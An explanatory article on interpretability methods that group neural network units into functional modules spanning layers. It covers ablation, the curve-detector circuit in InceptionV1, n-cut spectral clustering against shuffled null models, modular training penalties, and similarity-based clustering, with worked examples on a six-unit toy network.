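# Grouping neural network units across layers to explain what a network does

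## Layers, units and groups that cross layers

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "labrador", by passing numbers through many simple calculations. Designers choose the overall structure, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are right. The trained network often works without anyone knowing how, and interpretability researchers try to find out.

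Explaining a network requires dividing it into parts, because nobody can follow millions of numbers at once. Networks are already divided into layers, the successive stages of their computation. But units that do one job together may be spread over several layers, each of which may also contain units that do other jobs. Researchers have therefore proposed dividing trained networks into functional groups that run across layers, and have developed methods for finding these groups and tests of whether they explain the network better than its layers do.

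### Units, weights and ablation

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, in the simplest case a single neuron. A unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the sum through a simple fixed function (a common one replaces negative values with zero). The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts mainly the weights.

Networks for images often use a convolutional design, in which a small set of weights, called a filter, slides across the image and produces an activation at every position. Together these activations form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, picture a whole layer's activations as a cube in which two axes give the position in the image and the third runs through the filters, or channels. Counting a whole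 channel as one unit is convenient. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any single number that depends on the input, but a neuron or a channel is enough to begin with.

In a toy network of six units, a1 and a2 feed b1 and b2, which feed c1 and c2. Links between units with the same number, such as a1 to b1 or b2 to c2, have weight 1. Crossing links, such as a1 to b2 or b2 to c1, have weight 0.1. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and applies no further function. If a1 is 1 and a2 is 0, then b1 is 1 and b2 is 0.1. So c1 is 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01, and c2 is 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2.

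One way to find out what b1 contributes is to set it to zero and run the network again. Then c1 drops from 1.01 to 0.01, while c2 drops only from 0.2 to 0.1, so b1 matters mostly for c1. This method is called ablation, which means switching off a part of the network, or replacing its activity with something uninformative, to see what changes. The result is harder to interpret in large networks because other pathways can compensate for the missing part, so a small effect does not prove that the part was doing nothing.

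A layer is a set of units that the architecture computes at the same step. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) defines layers so that every neuron belongs to exactly one layer and no neuron depends on another in its own layer. A machine can therefore compute a whole layer in parallel once the layers feeding it are done. Layers are thus a partition of the units, which means each unit is in exactly one group. The six toy units can be partitioned in 203 ways, including the division into three layers.

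A module is a group of units that somebody proposes as one functional part, whatever layers the units are in. In some proposals, modules consist of things other than units, such as individual weights. Modules can overlap or leave units out, so they need not form a partition.

### The case for layers

In a plain feedforward network, each layer feeds only the next, so later layers depend on the input only through the current layer. In the toy network, b1 and b2 are enough to compute c1 and c2 exactly, and a1 and a2 provide no further information about them.

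Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, give the standard mathematical form of this point. Write X for the input, M₁ to M_L for the hidden layers (those between input and output) and Y for the output. The network is then a Markov chain, X → M₁ → M₂ → … → M_L → Y, a sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones only through the term just before it. Mutual information, written I(X; M), measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For any such chain the data processing inequality holds:

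I(X; M₁) ≥ I(X; M₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X; Y)

A later layer can lose information about the input but can never recover it. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) concludes from this that plain networks of this kind can be split at any layer into an encoder followed by a decoder. A layer-by-layer explanation therefore cannot miss a route through the network, because everything the network computes from the input has to pass through each layer in turn. Few other ways of grouping units guarantee this.

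Units in later layers also tend to detect more complex features. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, better known as InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found edge detectors in the earlier layers and detectors for more complex shapes and parts of objects in the later ones.

The guarantee comes from the wiring, though, so it also holds for a network with random weights that does nothing useful. A reader can use it to locate all the information at a given step, but not to learn what the network does with that information.

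### The case against

Designers choose a network's layers before training begins. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) contrast the structure that emerges in training with what programmers typically fix in advance, including the number of layers, the number of units in each and the connections between them. Training rewards correct outputs and does not require a function to fill exactly one layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) claims more broadly that a network's obvious structural components often do not match functional roles. Its examples are neurons, parameters, filters and attention heads (the components of language models that move information between words). It does not list layers, but they are also part of the design chosen before training.

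A layer also does many things at once. The channels of a single GoogLeNet layer include detectors for floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. Some neurons respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars, possibly because networks can store more features than they have neurons (superposition). Olah and colleagues thought that dividing the cube of activations by neuron, position or channel was a poor basis for an explanation. They instead grouped activations that rise and fall together, using matrix factorization, which summarises a large table of numbers by a few recurring patterns. This reduced a very large number of neurons to a few groups, but each image needed its own set. They also wanted the groups in earlier layers to combine naturally into the groups in later ones, and proposed a formula for this, though they were not confident it was the best one.

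Skip connections carry a layer's output past later layers directly to more distant ones, so a single layer no longer has to carry everything. Lee and Bajić studied a 23-layer U-Net, a network that marks out regions of an image, in this case cell nuclei. Its four skip connections run from layers 1, 3, 5 and 7 to layers 20, 17, 14 and 11, respectively. At the layers where two streams merge, the estimated information about the input went up in the early stages of training, which the inequality rules out in a plain chain. Finishing the computation from layer 9 onward requires the output of layer 9 and the stored outputs of layers 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the "step" here consists of outputs from five layers.

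The wiring diagram does not show whether a given skip connection matters. Lee and Bajić trained four versions of the U-Net for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training images). The version without the outermost connection reached full accuracy between epochs 2,000 and 3,000, as the original did. The version without the outer two needed about 8,000 epochs, and the version without the outer three never reached full accuracy. The information estimates used to choose the versions are rough, because the method had to collapse the possible outputs into 64 clusters, but the accuracy results do not depend on them.

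Many current networks, including the transformers behind chatbots, use a different kind of skip. Each block of layers adds its output to a running total, and later blocks read from that total. The total is still a complete cut, because everything later depends on the input only through it. But it mixes the contributions of all the earlier blocks, and the ninth block may depend heavily on something the second block added, with the blocks in between playing no part.

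### The curve-detector circuit

The argument so far shows that a function can spread over several layers, and InceptionV1 contains an example. The network was trained to sort photographs into categories that have little to do with curves, yet some of its units detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examines ten of these units in layer 3b, the fifth convolutional layer. Each responds most strongly to a curve at one orientation, and its response weakens as the curve rotates away from that orientation.

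To test whether these units detect curves or only things that tend to be curved, such as clocks, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand for one of the ten units. The team also drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time. Activations depended strongly on orientation and little on colour or fill. Some simple drawings pushed activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary photographs. When the unit fires, it usually fires weakly, and the evidence that it is detecting curves is less clear in those cases. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output when each activation was weighted by its size. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and misfires, which is plausible because a closer look revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves.

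A follow-up by Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021), *Curve Circuits*, traced how the network computes these detectors from the input. The team made a picture of what most excites each unit in the first five convolutional layers, and sorted each layer's units into families by what they respond to. Then they followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors. The circuit starts with Gabor filters, which respond to a short stretch of edge at a particular angle. These combine into crude line detectors, which combine into proper line detectors and early curve detectors, and those combine into the curve detectors of 3b. According to Kästner and Crook, the circuit spans five early layers and includes about 50,000 parameters, but its algorithm can be described in a few English sentences. The architecture doesn't mark the circuit out as a separate part. It formed during training,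 as Rabiza (2024) stresses in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*.

The team then rebuilt the curve detectors by setting the weights of a blank network by hand, following their description. They showed the new network and the trained one the same artificial curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the handmade detectors' responses came close to those of the trained ones. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a wrong account would probably have failed.

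That seems right for the algorithm, since the description was good enough to produce the behaviour without any training. The successful copy is weaker evidence about which units belong in the group, because units outside the circuit may still contribute to the original, and units inside it may also do other things. Line detectors, for example, are presumably useful for more than curves, but a strict partition would have to assign each of them to one job.

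The units that detect curves and the units in the circuit are also different groups. Curve detectors occur in four consecutive layers, from the third convolutional layer to the one after 3b, and belong together because they respond to similar things. The circuit runs from the first convolutional layer to the fifth and includes edge and line detectors that do not respond to curves as such, but help build the same result. A method that looks for similar responses and a method that looks for strong connections could therefore return different groups even if both worked perfectly.

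Layers still matter in this example. The researchers sorted units into families layer by layer, and their account of the circuit, from edges to lines to curves, follows the order of the layers. But they dropped the assumption that everything in a layer belongs to the same step.

### Virtual layers, and two ways to divide the toy network

"Virtual layer" is a convenient label for a module that spans several architectural layers and serves as one step in an explanation. It is not an established term, and no paper appears to define it this way. Explainability papers also use the phrase, or a close variant, for an extra layer that they insert to change the representation. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer that turns a sound wave into frequencies and back, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions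 by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) does something similar with the activations inside a network. Such a layer does not change the network's output or group units from different layers.

The toy network can be divided naturally into three layers based on its architecture, or into two columns based on its strong links. Each column would be a virtual layer in the sense above.

| Division | Groups | Link weight inside groups | Link weight between groups |
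| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three layers | a1, a2 / b1, b2 / c1, c2 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Two columns | a1, b1, c1 / a2, b2, c2 | 4 | 0.4 |

The columns are much better groups than the layers when judged by connection weight, because they keep 4 of the total 4.4 inside the groups and the layers keep none. They also give a simpler explanation, in which the first column passes a1 along to c1 and the second passes a2 along to c2.

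The column account is slightly wrong. It predicts c1 = a1, but working through all the links gives c1 = 1.01 × a1 + 0.2 × a2. Each crossing link has a weight of only 0.1, but a2 affects c1 by two routes, through b1 and through b2, and their effects add up. A deeper network with the same pattern would have more routes and more leakage between columns. The layer account avoids this error because b1 and b2 together determine c1 and c2 exactly, but it describes each step as a mixture of two jobs that hardly interact.

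Much of the disagreement over layers and modules is about this tradeoff. A layer in a plain network is a complete step in the computation, but its units serve different functions. The units in a good cross-layer module nearly all serve one function, but the module exchanges some signals with units outside it. Cross-layer modules can also have no clear order. When a1 feeds b2 and a2 feeds b1, each column depends on the other, so neither comes first.

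## Grouping units by the strength of their connections

The two columns of the toy network are easy to spot because it has only six units. Finding such groups in a network with thousands of units requires a score for how cleanly a division separates the units, and a procedure for finding high-scoring divisions. Researchers borrowed both from the study of graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by links (edges).

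### From a network to a graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues turned trained image classifiers into graphs. Some of the classifiers were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. In an MLP's graph, each unit is a node, including the inputs and outputs, and each nonzero weight is an undirected edge. The edge's strength is the weight's absolute value, so weights of −2 and 2 give equally strong edges. The graph leaves out the biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums.

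In convolutional networks, each channel of a hidden convolutional layer becomes a node. A small grid of weights, often three by three, connects each pair of channels in neighbouring layers, and the weight of the edge between them is the sum of the absolute values in that grid. Many of these networks also rescale each channel with batch normalisation, so Filan and colleagues adjusted the edge weights to account for it.

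Building the graph requires no images, so a poor choice of test data cannot distort it. However, the graph does not show how active each unit is in practice.

### Scoring a division with the n-cut

The degree of a unit is the total strength of its edges. The volume of a group, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. Write W(X, X̄) for the total strength of the edges that run from the group X to units outside it. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into k groups is

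n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k, X̄_k)/vol(X_k)

Each term in the n-cut is the share of a group's connection weight that leaves the group. The n-cut is 0 if no edge crosses between groups and k if every edge does. Dividing it by k gives the average share that leaves a group.

In the toy network, the units in layers a and c each have degree 1.1 and those in layer b have degree 2.2. Each column has a volume of 4.4, and the four crossing links have a total weight of 0.4.

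| Division | Calculation | n-cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two columns | 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4 | 0.18 |
| Layer a against layers b and c | 2.2/2.2 + 2.2/6.6 | 1.33 |
| Three layers | 2.2/2.2 + 4.4/4.4 + 2.2/2.2 | 3 |

The columns score much better than the layers, but layers would score badly whatever the weights. A layer of a plain network has no internal links, so it always adds exactly 1 to the n-cut. Three layers therefore always score 3, the worst possible score for three groups. Putting b and c together lowers the score to 1.33 only because the links between those two layers now count as internal. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work by Filan and colleagues, accordingly does not count layers as modules in the network-science sense.

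The n-cut is useful for comparing cross-layer divisions with each other, or the best divisions of two networks, but not for determining whether layers or cross-layer groups explain a network better.

### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large graph. The MLPs that Filan and colleagues used most often had up to 1,818 units, which can be split into just two groups in about 10⁵⁴⁷ ways. The researchers used spectral clustering, a standard method that solves an easier version of the problem and then rounds the answer.

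The easier version gives each unit a number instead of a group. A good set of numbers gives similar values to strongly connected units. For a list of numbers u, with one entry per unit, this ratio measures how badly it does:

Σ Aᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)² / Σ dᵢuᵢ²

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between units i and j, dᵢ is the degree of unit i, and the sum in the numerator counts each edge once. A strong edge between units assigned very different numbers makes the ratio large. The steps are as follows.

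1. Put the edge strengths in a table A and the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty table D. Compute the Laplacian, L = D − A, and the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹L.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. For this table, the eigenvalue equals the ratio above, so the smallest eigenvalues belong to the best lists.
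3. Give each unit k coordinates, one from each eigenvector.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means. This procedure places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

In the toy network with k = 2, the smallest eigenvalue is 0. Its eigenvector assigns 1 to every unit, as in any connected graph, so it doesn't help separate them. The next eigenvalue is 0.18, and its eigenvector assigns 1 to a1, b1 and c1 and −1 to a2, b2 and c2. Using these two values as coordinates puts the units of the first column at (1, 1) and those of the second at (1, −1), so k-means groups the units by column.

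The sum of the k smallest eigenvalues is also a lower bound on the n-cut of any division into k groups. In the toy network, this sum is 0 + 0.18 = 0.18. Grouping the units by column gives an n-cut of exactly 0.18, so no other split into two groups can have a lower one. In real networks, the units do not fall on exactly two points, so the rounding in the last step can miss the best division.

The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, k. Filan and colleagues used 12 for their main results. They found similar patterns with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but not with 2, where none of their 40 pruned MLPs split more cleanly than all of its randomised copies.

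### Comparing trained networks with shuffled ones

Those randomised copies are a null model, which shows what score would arise by chance. A clustering algorithm can find some weakly connected groups in any uneven set of weights, especially after pruning, which sets the weakest weights to zero. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, clustered the result in the same way, and repeated this 50 times. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights in each layer, so if the original network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled ones, that arrangement probably matters.

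The MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Before training, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4. After ordinary training on digits, it was 10.02, compared with 10.17 for the shuffles. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered it to 8.88, and adding dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, lowered it to 8.35. For each of these training methods, all five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffles.

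The team also tested convolutional networks, including six that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 100 shuffles for these six.

| Network | Training images | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, pruned | Digits | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| MLP, dropout, pruned | Digits | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional network, dropout, pruned | Digits | 10.27 | 10.07 |
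| VGG, pruned | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.13 | 3.60 |
| VGG, dropout, pruned | CIFAR-10 | 6.34 | 7.98 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 7.33 | 7.66 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 7.90 | 8.51 |
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 |
| Inception-V3 | ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 |

All six ImageNet networks had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but the differences are small, at about 1% for ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its architecture, which has parallel branches. The shuffles keep that architecture and have almost as low an n-cut, so nearly all of the network's apparent modularity was there before training.

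The groups are also strongly connected to each other. In the pruned MLPs with dropout, an n-cut of 8.35 for 12 groups means that on average about 70% of a group's connection weight goes to other groups, compared with 77% for the shuffles and 9% for the toy columns. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* acknowledges that the trained networks are still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems more accurate than its title.

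Some networks, such as the pruned VGG without dropout in the table, were much less clusterable than their shuffles. MLPs trained on digits with an L₁ penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, scored 10.06 after pruning, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. A low score may not mean much, though. Networks trained with an L₂ penalty, which penalizes large weights more heavily, occasionally scored near zero for the uninteresting reason that a few neurons had become almost completely disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues understandably retrained those networks until the score was well above zero.

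These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks are image classifiers with designs from the mid-2010s, and none is a transformer. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, later tried a version of spectral clustering that handles one weight matrix at a time. When they split a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two groups, about 0.6 of the squared weight stayed within the groups, compared with 0.5 expected for random groups. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, and call the groups in ordinary networks "highly enmeshed".

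### What produces the clusters

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into each image. In one dataset both digits were the same, so either half was enough to determine the answer. In the other, the digits were chosen separately and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network would benefit from processing the halves separately and combining the results at the end.

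After pruning, networks trained on the sums had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and those trained on matching digits had 8.92, against 9.04, which fits the hypothesis. With pictures of clothing, though, the networks trained on sums had a slightly higher n-cut than the others (8.64 against 8.45), although the gap to their shuffles was still larger. A different test went against the hypothesis. The team mixed the digits with images of vertical lines, expecting separate regions to handle the two kinds of image and lower the n-cut, but the mixed networks scored between those trained on digits alone and those trained on lines alone.

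Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of pure noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. The networks' n-cuts did not change during training, and after pruning they were no lower than those of the shuffled networks, so the training procedure alone does not create clusters. The team then cut the data to 3,000 noise images, trained for longer and left out dropout. All ten networks memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15.

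Clusters therefore appear when a network learns something, but a network that has memorised noise is about as clusterable as one that has learned to recognise digits. It is hard to see what distinct, meaningful functions the groups in the network that memorised noise could have, so a low n-cut alone is weak evidence that groups have functions a person could name.

### Grouping units with similar connections

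Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino had earlier taken a different approach in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017). Most methods for finding communities in a network assume that members of a community have many links with each other. They pointed out that this assumption fails within a layer, because units in the same layer do not connect. They instead grouped units that connect to the same other units, whether or not they connect to each other.

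The method handles one layer at a time. For each unit, it records the links to units in the layers just before and after, ignoring weights below a chosen threshold. Each community of units has its own probabilities of linking to those neighbouring units. The algorithm starts from random guesses, then alternates between estimating how likely each unit is to belong to each community, given its links, and re-estimating each community's link probabilities from its likely members. Watanabe and colleagues repeated these two steps 200 times from each of ten starting points and kept the result that fitted best.

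Each of these communities contains units from only one layer, because the method never compares units from different layers. In the toy network, it therefore doesn't group a1 with b1. With a threshold of 0.5, a1 links only to b1 and a2 only to b2, so the method would put a1 and a2 in separate communities if allowed two.

Groups that cross layers appear only in the next step. Watanabe and colleagues drew a single "bundled connection" between two communities in neighbouring layers if enough of their units were linked. This produces a module graph, in which each node is a community. A chain of communities through several layers can then serve as a column.

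One test used data from three independent artificial networks, with the inputs and outputs merged into one dataset. A single network with 45 units per layer learned to reproduce the data, and the method separated it into the original three parts. A second test added bundles of links between the three artificial networks. The method still recovered almost the right groups with up to seven bundles, but not with eight or more.

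In a network trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, one such chain started from a small set of inputs, including the number of general households and the population aged 15 to 64. It passed through one community in each hidden layer and ended at outputs such as the numbers of single and elderly households. This division of labour is plausible, but Watanabe and colleagues did not compare it with a null model.

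The same team acknowledged the following year that the picture also changes greatly with the threshold for drawing a bundled connection. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, kept the layer-by-layer communities but measured their roles directly. They replaced one input with its average value and recorded how much each community's activations changed. They also replaced a community's activations with their averages and recorded the effect on each output. In a network that predicted vegetable prices, one community in the last hidden layer mainly affected the prediction for taro, and another affected the predictions for the other vegetables. In a network that recognised simple shapes, several communities in the same layer had similar roles even though their connections differed.

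Later in 2018, Watanabe's *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* grouped hidden units by correlations instead of weights. It described each unit by its correlations with every input and every output, and grouped units whose correlations were similar. This comparison doesn't depend on which layer a unit is in, so one cluster can contain units from distant layers. Watanabe mentions this mainly as a difficulty for drawing diagrams of deep networks, but a search for virtual layers requires it.

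### Training networks to split more cleanly

If ordinary training leaves groups entangled, researchers can change the training. Filan and colleagues tried two such changes, one of which penalises the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian. Small eigenvalues mean that a graph is easy to divide, so reducing them should produce cleaner groups.

Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on small MLPs that classified digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. In pruned networks, it lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven out of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled versions, up from four. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so the number of errors rose by more than half, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss as small. Without pruning, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, but only one network in ten had a lower n-cut than all its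 shuffled versions.

The other method adds almost no computation. Before training, it gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. It then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which keeps the average size of the weights the same. Training then proceeds as usual. In pruned MLPs trained on digits, the n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75, while accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 98.3%. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

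Neither experiment measured whether the networks became easier to interpret. This is a particular concern with the tags, because they divide the neurons before the network has learned anything. The n-cut would be low whether training gave each group its own function or spread every function across groups with weak links between them.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took their inspiration from brains, where long connections cost energy and space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position on a plane, with each layer forming a row. Training then minimises

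prediction error + λ × Σ (length of connection × absolute weight)

with a similar term for the biases. The number λ sets how much wiring costs compared with mistakes. Every so often, the procedure also swaps the positions of two neurons in the same row, along with all their connections, if this shortens the wiring. A swap does not change the network's output, but it can free the training from a layout that small adjustments to the weights would never improve.

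In one test, the network had to calculate two formulas, one from inputs 1 and 3 and the other from inputs 2 and 4. During training, it split into two separate modules, each running from its own inputs through the hidden layers to its own output. These modules are like the toy network's columns without the leaks, and they are visible in a plain drawing of the weights.

Another network, trained to add two numbers modulo 59 (dividing the sum by 59 and keeping the remainder), formed three parallel modules. Removing one lowered accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. The network seems to need all three because each supplies part of the answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but in a majority vote, two accurate modules should still usually produce the right answer without the third.

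The loss of accuracy depends on the task. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and on modular addition it stayed at 100%. On two of the three formula tasks, the error grew roughly eightfold and elevenfold but remained small. Liu and colleagues give no score for the gain in interpretability, since their evidence is mostly drawings and the explanations they could work out from them.

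The modules are also not unique. Changing the starting weights by about one part in a million made the network's later layers noticeably different, although the network still had a similar tree-like shape. Liu and colleagues tested only small problems and did not know whether the method would work on large ones. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the distance penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and adds methods for extracting the modules automatically instead of finding them by eye.

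Golechha and co-authors measured interpretability more directly, and their conclusion changed along the way. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, trained networks to avoid interactions between groups and reported that the groups learned separate, smaller circuits for different kinds of image. The longer 2025 paper by Golechha and colleagues defines clusterability as

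C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

and rewards the network for a high C as well as for correct answers. The formula applies to one weight matrix at a time, so a group consists of some of the units on the input side of the matrix and some on the output side. The researchers simply cut the units into equal blocks in order, because starting from a calculated clustering made no lasting difference.

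They then tested each group in two ways. Switching off all the other groups shows whether one group is sufficient for a task, and switching off only that group shows whether it is necessary. In a network with four groups trained on CIFAR-10, one group appeared both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another for deer. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, about 30% of correctly predicted words needed all four groups when the model was trained without the reward, compared with about 1% when it was trained with the reward.

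The team also pruned every connection that a network did not need to recognise a given class of image. The part that remained was 61% larger on average in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network than in the modular one. They reported no loss of overall performance on the tasks they tried. Some of the reduction may be automatic, because the modular network's training had already pushed most connections between groups towards zero.

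A revised abstract, listed by the research training programme MATS, drops the claim about specialisation and says that the modular networks "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits". The tests behind it also covered the Pythia and Gemma families of language models. Golechha had also withdrawn the 2024 paper by then. The necessary-and-sufficient results for trucks and deer therefore seem unrepresentative of what this kind of training generally does. Smaller circuits are still easier to search, but a group with few outside connections can evidently contain a mixture of jobs, just as a layer does.

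### Why strong connections can mislead

A network's weights, and therefore its graph, can change without changing its behaviour. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation 10 times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the effect on the rest of the network.

Multiplying the weights into b1 by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the toy network's output c1 unchanged at 1.01 × a1 + 0.2 × a2, but raises the n-cut of the two columns from 0.18 to 0.29. The link from b1 to c1 now has a strength of only 0.1, the same as the link from b2 to c1, and moving c1 into the second column lowers the n-cut to 0.28. Grouping c1 with a2 therefore scores better than grouping it with a1, although c1 depends five times as much on a1.

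To avoid this problem, Filan and colleagues rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights had a fixed overall size. Otherwise, training with their eigenvalue penalty would have lowered the score by rescaling units, without making the network any more modular. The fixed size makes scores comparable, but it is a convention, and another convention could give different groups.

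Even with a sensible scale, a strong connection does not show that two units share a function. A large weight from a unit that is almost never active has little effect. Many small weights can have a large effect if the units behind them are active together, or cancel out if they are not. Taking absolute values also treats inhibition the same as excitation, so a cat detector and a dog detector could end up in the same group because one inhibits the other.

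Clustering can also separate units that belong together. InceptionV1's curve detectors in layer 3b have no direct connections to each other, so a clustering algorithm will group them only if they share enough neighbours. Hod and colleagues later used ablation to test whether units in such clusters work together. The weights alone are not enough to determine this, because how much a connection matters depends on the activations that pass through it.

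## Grouping units by what they respond to and what they affect

A unit's function can mean either the inputs that make it active or the outputs that change when its activity changes. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls these upstream and downstream information. Two units can respond to similar inputs but affect different outputs. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, two units might both respond to a closed loop, but one raises the score for 6 and the other the score for 9.

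### Upstream and downstream similarity

Lange and colleagues measured how similar each pair of units in a layer is, using two upstream measures and two downstream ones.

| Measure | Kind | Two units count as similar if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations rise and fall together across inputs |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | the same small changes to an input affect both |
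| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes in their activity move the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activity of the other |

All four measures ignore sign, so two units that always do the opposite of each other count as similar. Each measure also has a normalised version, which stops a few very active units from dominating, so there are eight in total.

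To turn similarities into groups, Lange and colleagues used modularity, or Q, a score that Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman developed in network science. It can be written as

Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²)

where the sum runs over the groups. Here e_c is the share of all the similarity that lies between members of group c, and a_c is the share that involves its members at all, with a pair that straddles two groups counting half towards each. If similarity were spread at random, about a_c² of it would fall inside the group, so Q measures how far the groups exceed chance. Putting every unit in one group gives a Q of 0.

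In the toy network, suppose a1 and a2 vary independently and by the same amount, and measure the similarity of two units by their correlation. Then a1's correlation is 0.98 with c1 and 0.19 with c2. Over all 15 pairs of units, 77% of the similarity lies inside the two columns, and each column has half of the total, so Q is 0.77 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.27. Grouping the units by layer instead gives a Q of −0.26. Unlike the n-cut, Q is not biased against layers here, because two units in the same layer can respond alike.

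Lange and colleagues clustered each hidden layer separately, so they never made this kind of comparison. They mention only that layers could in principle be joined before clustering.

Their experiment used 270 small networks that classified handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in the type and strength of regularisation, a change to training that discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The team dropped 21 networks with an accuracy below 80%, then searched for the division with the highest Q in each layer. They started with a spectral method and improved the result by repeatedly reassigning randomly chosen units.

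Different upstream measures usually produced similar groups, as did different downstream measures. But upstream and downstream groups had little in common, and they agreed only slightly more in trained networks than in 500 untrained ones. The team had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results.

Dropout also raised Q more than any other kind of regularisation, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many units. They attribute this to dropout turning units into near-copies of each other, so that the network still works when one of them is off. They suggest this may also be why dropout made networks more clusterable in the work by Filan and colleagues. A high Q can therefore reflect redundancy without any division of labour.

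These are tiny networks, and reading digits may not have a natural modular solution. Still, the result makes it risky to group units by their responses and then assume that each group has its own effect on the output.

### Grouping within layers and linking the groups

Several later methods also group units one layer at a time and then add links between the groups. *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called InnerSightNet. Like the early method of Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, it groups the units of a layer by their shared connections, but it treats positive and negative connections separately. It tries every number of groups from 1 to 20 and keeps the one with the highest score. Lan and colleagues also call this score Q, but it is a different quantity that combines input sensitivity, the consistency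 of the units' outputs and a variant of Newman's modularity.

In a network for handwritten digits with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, the method found 14, 15 and 10 groups. Switching off one group in the first layer reduced accuracy on 3s by about 33%, and on 1s and 2s by 5% to 6%. Lan and colleagues suggest that the group may detect curves and angles that these digits share, but the accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

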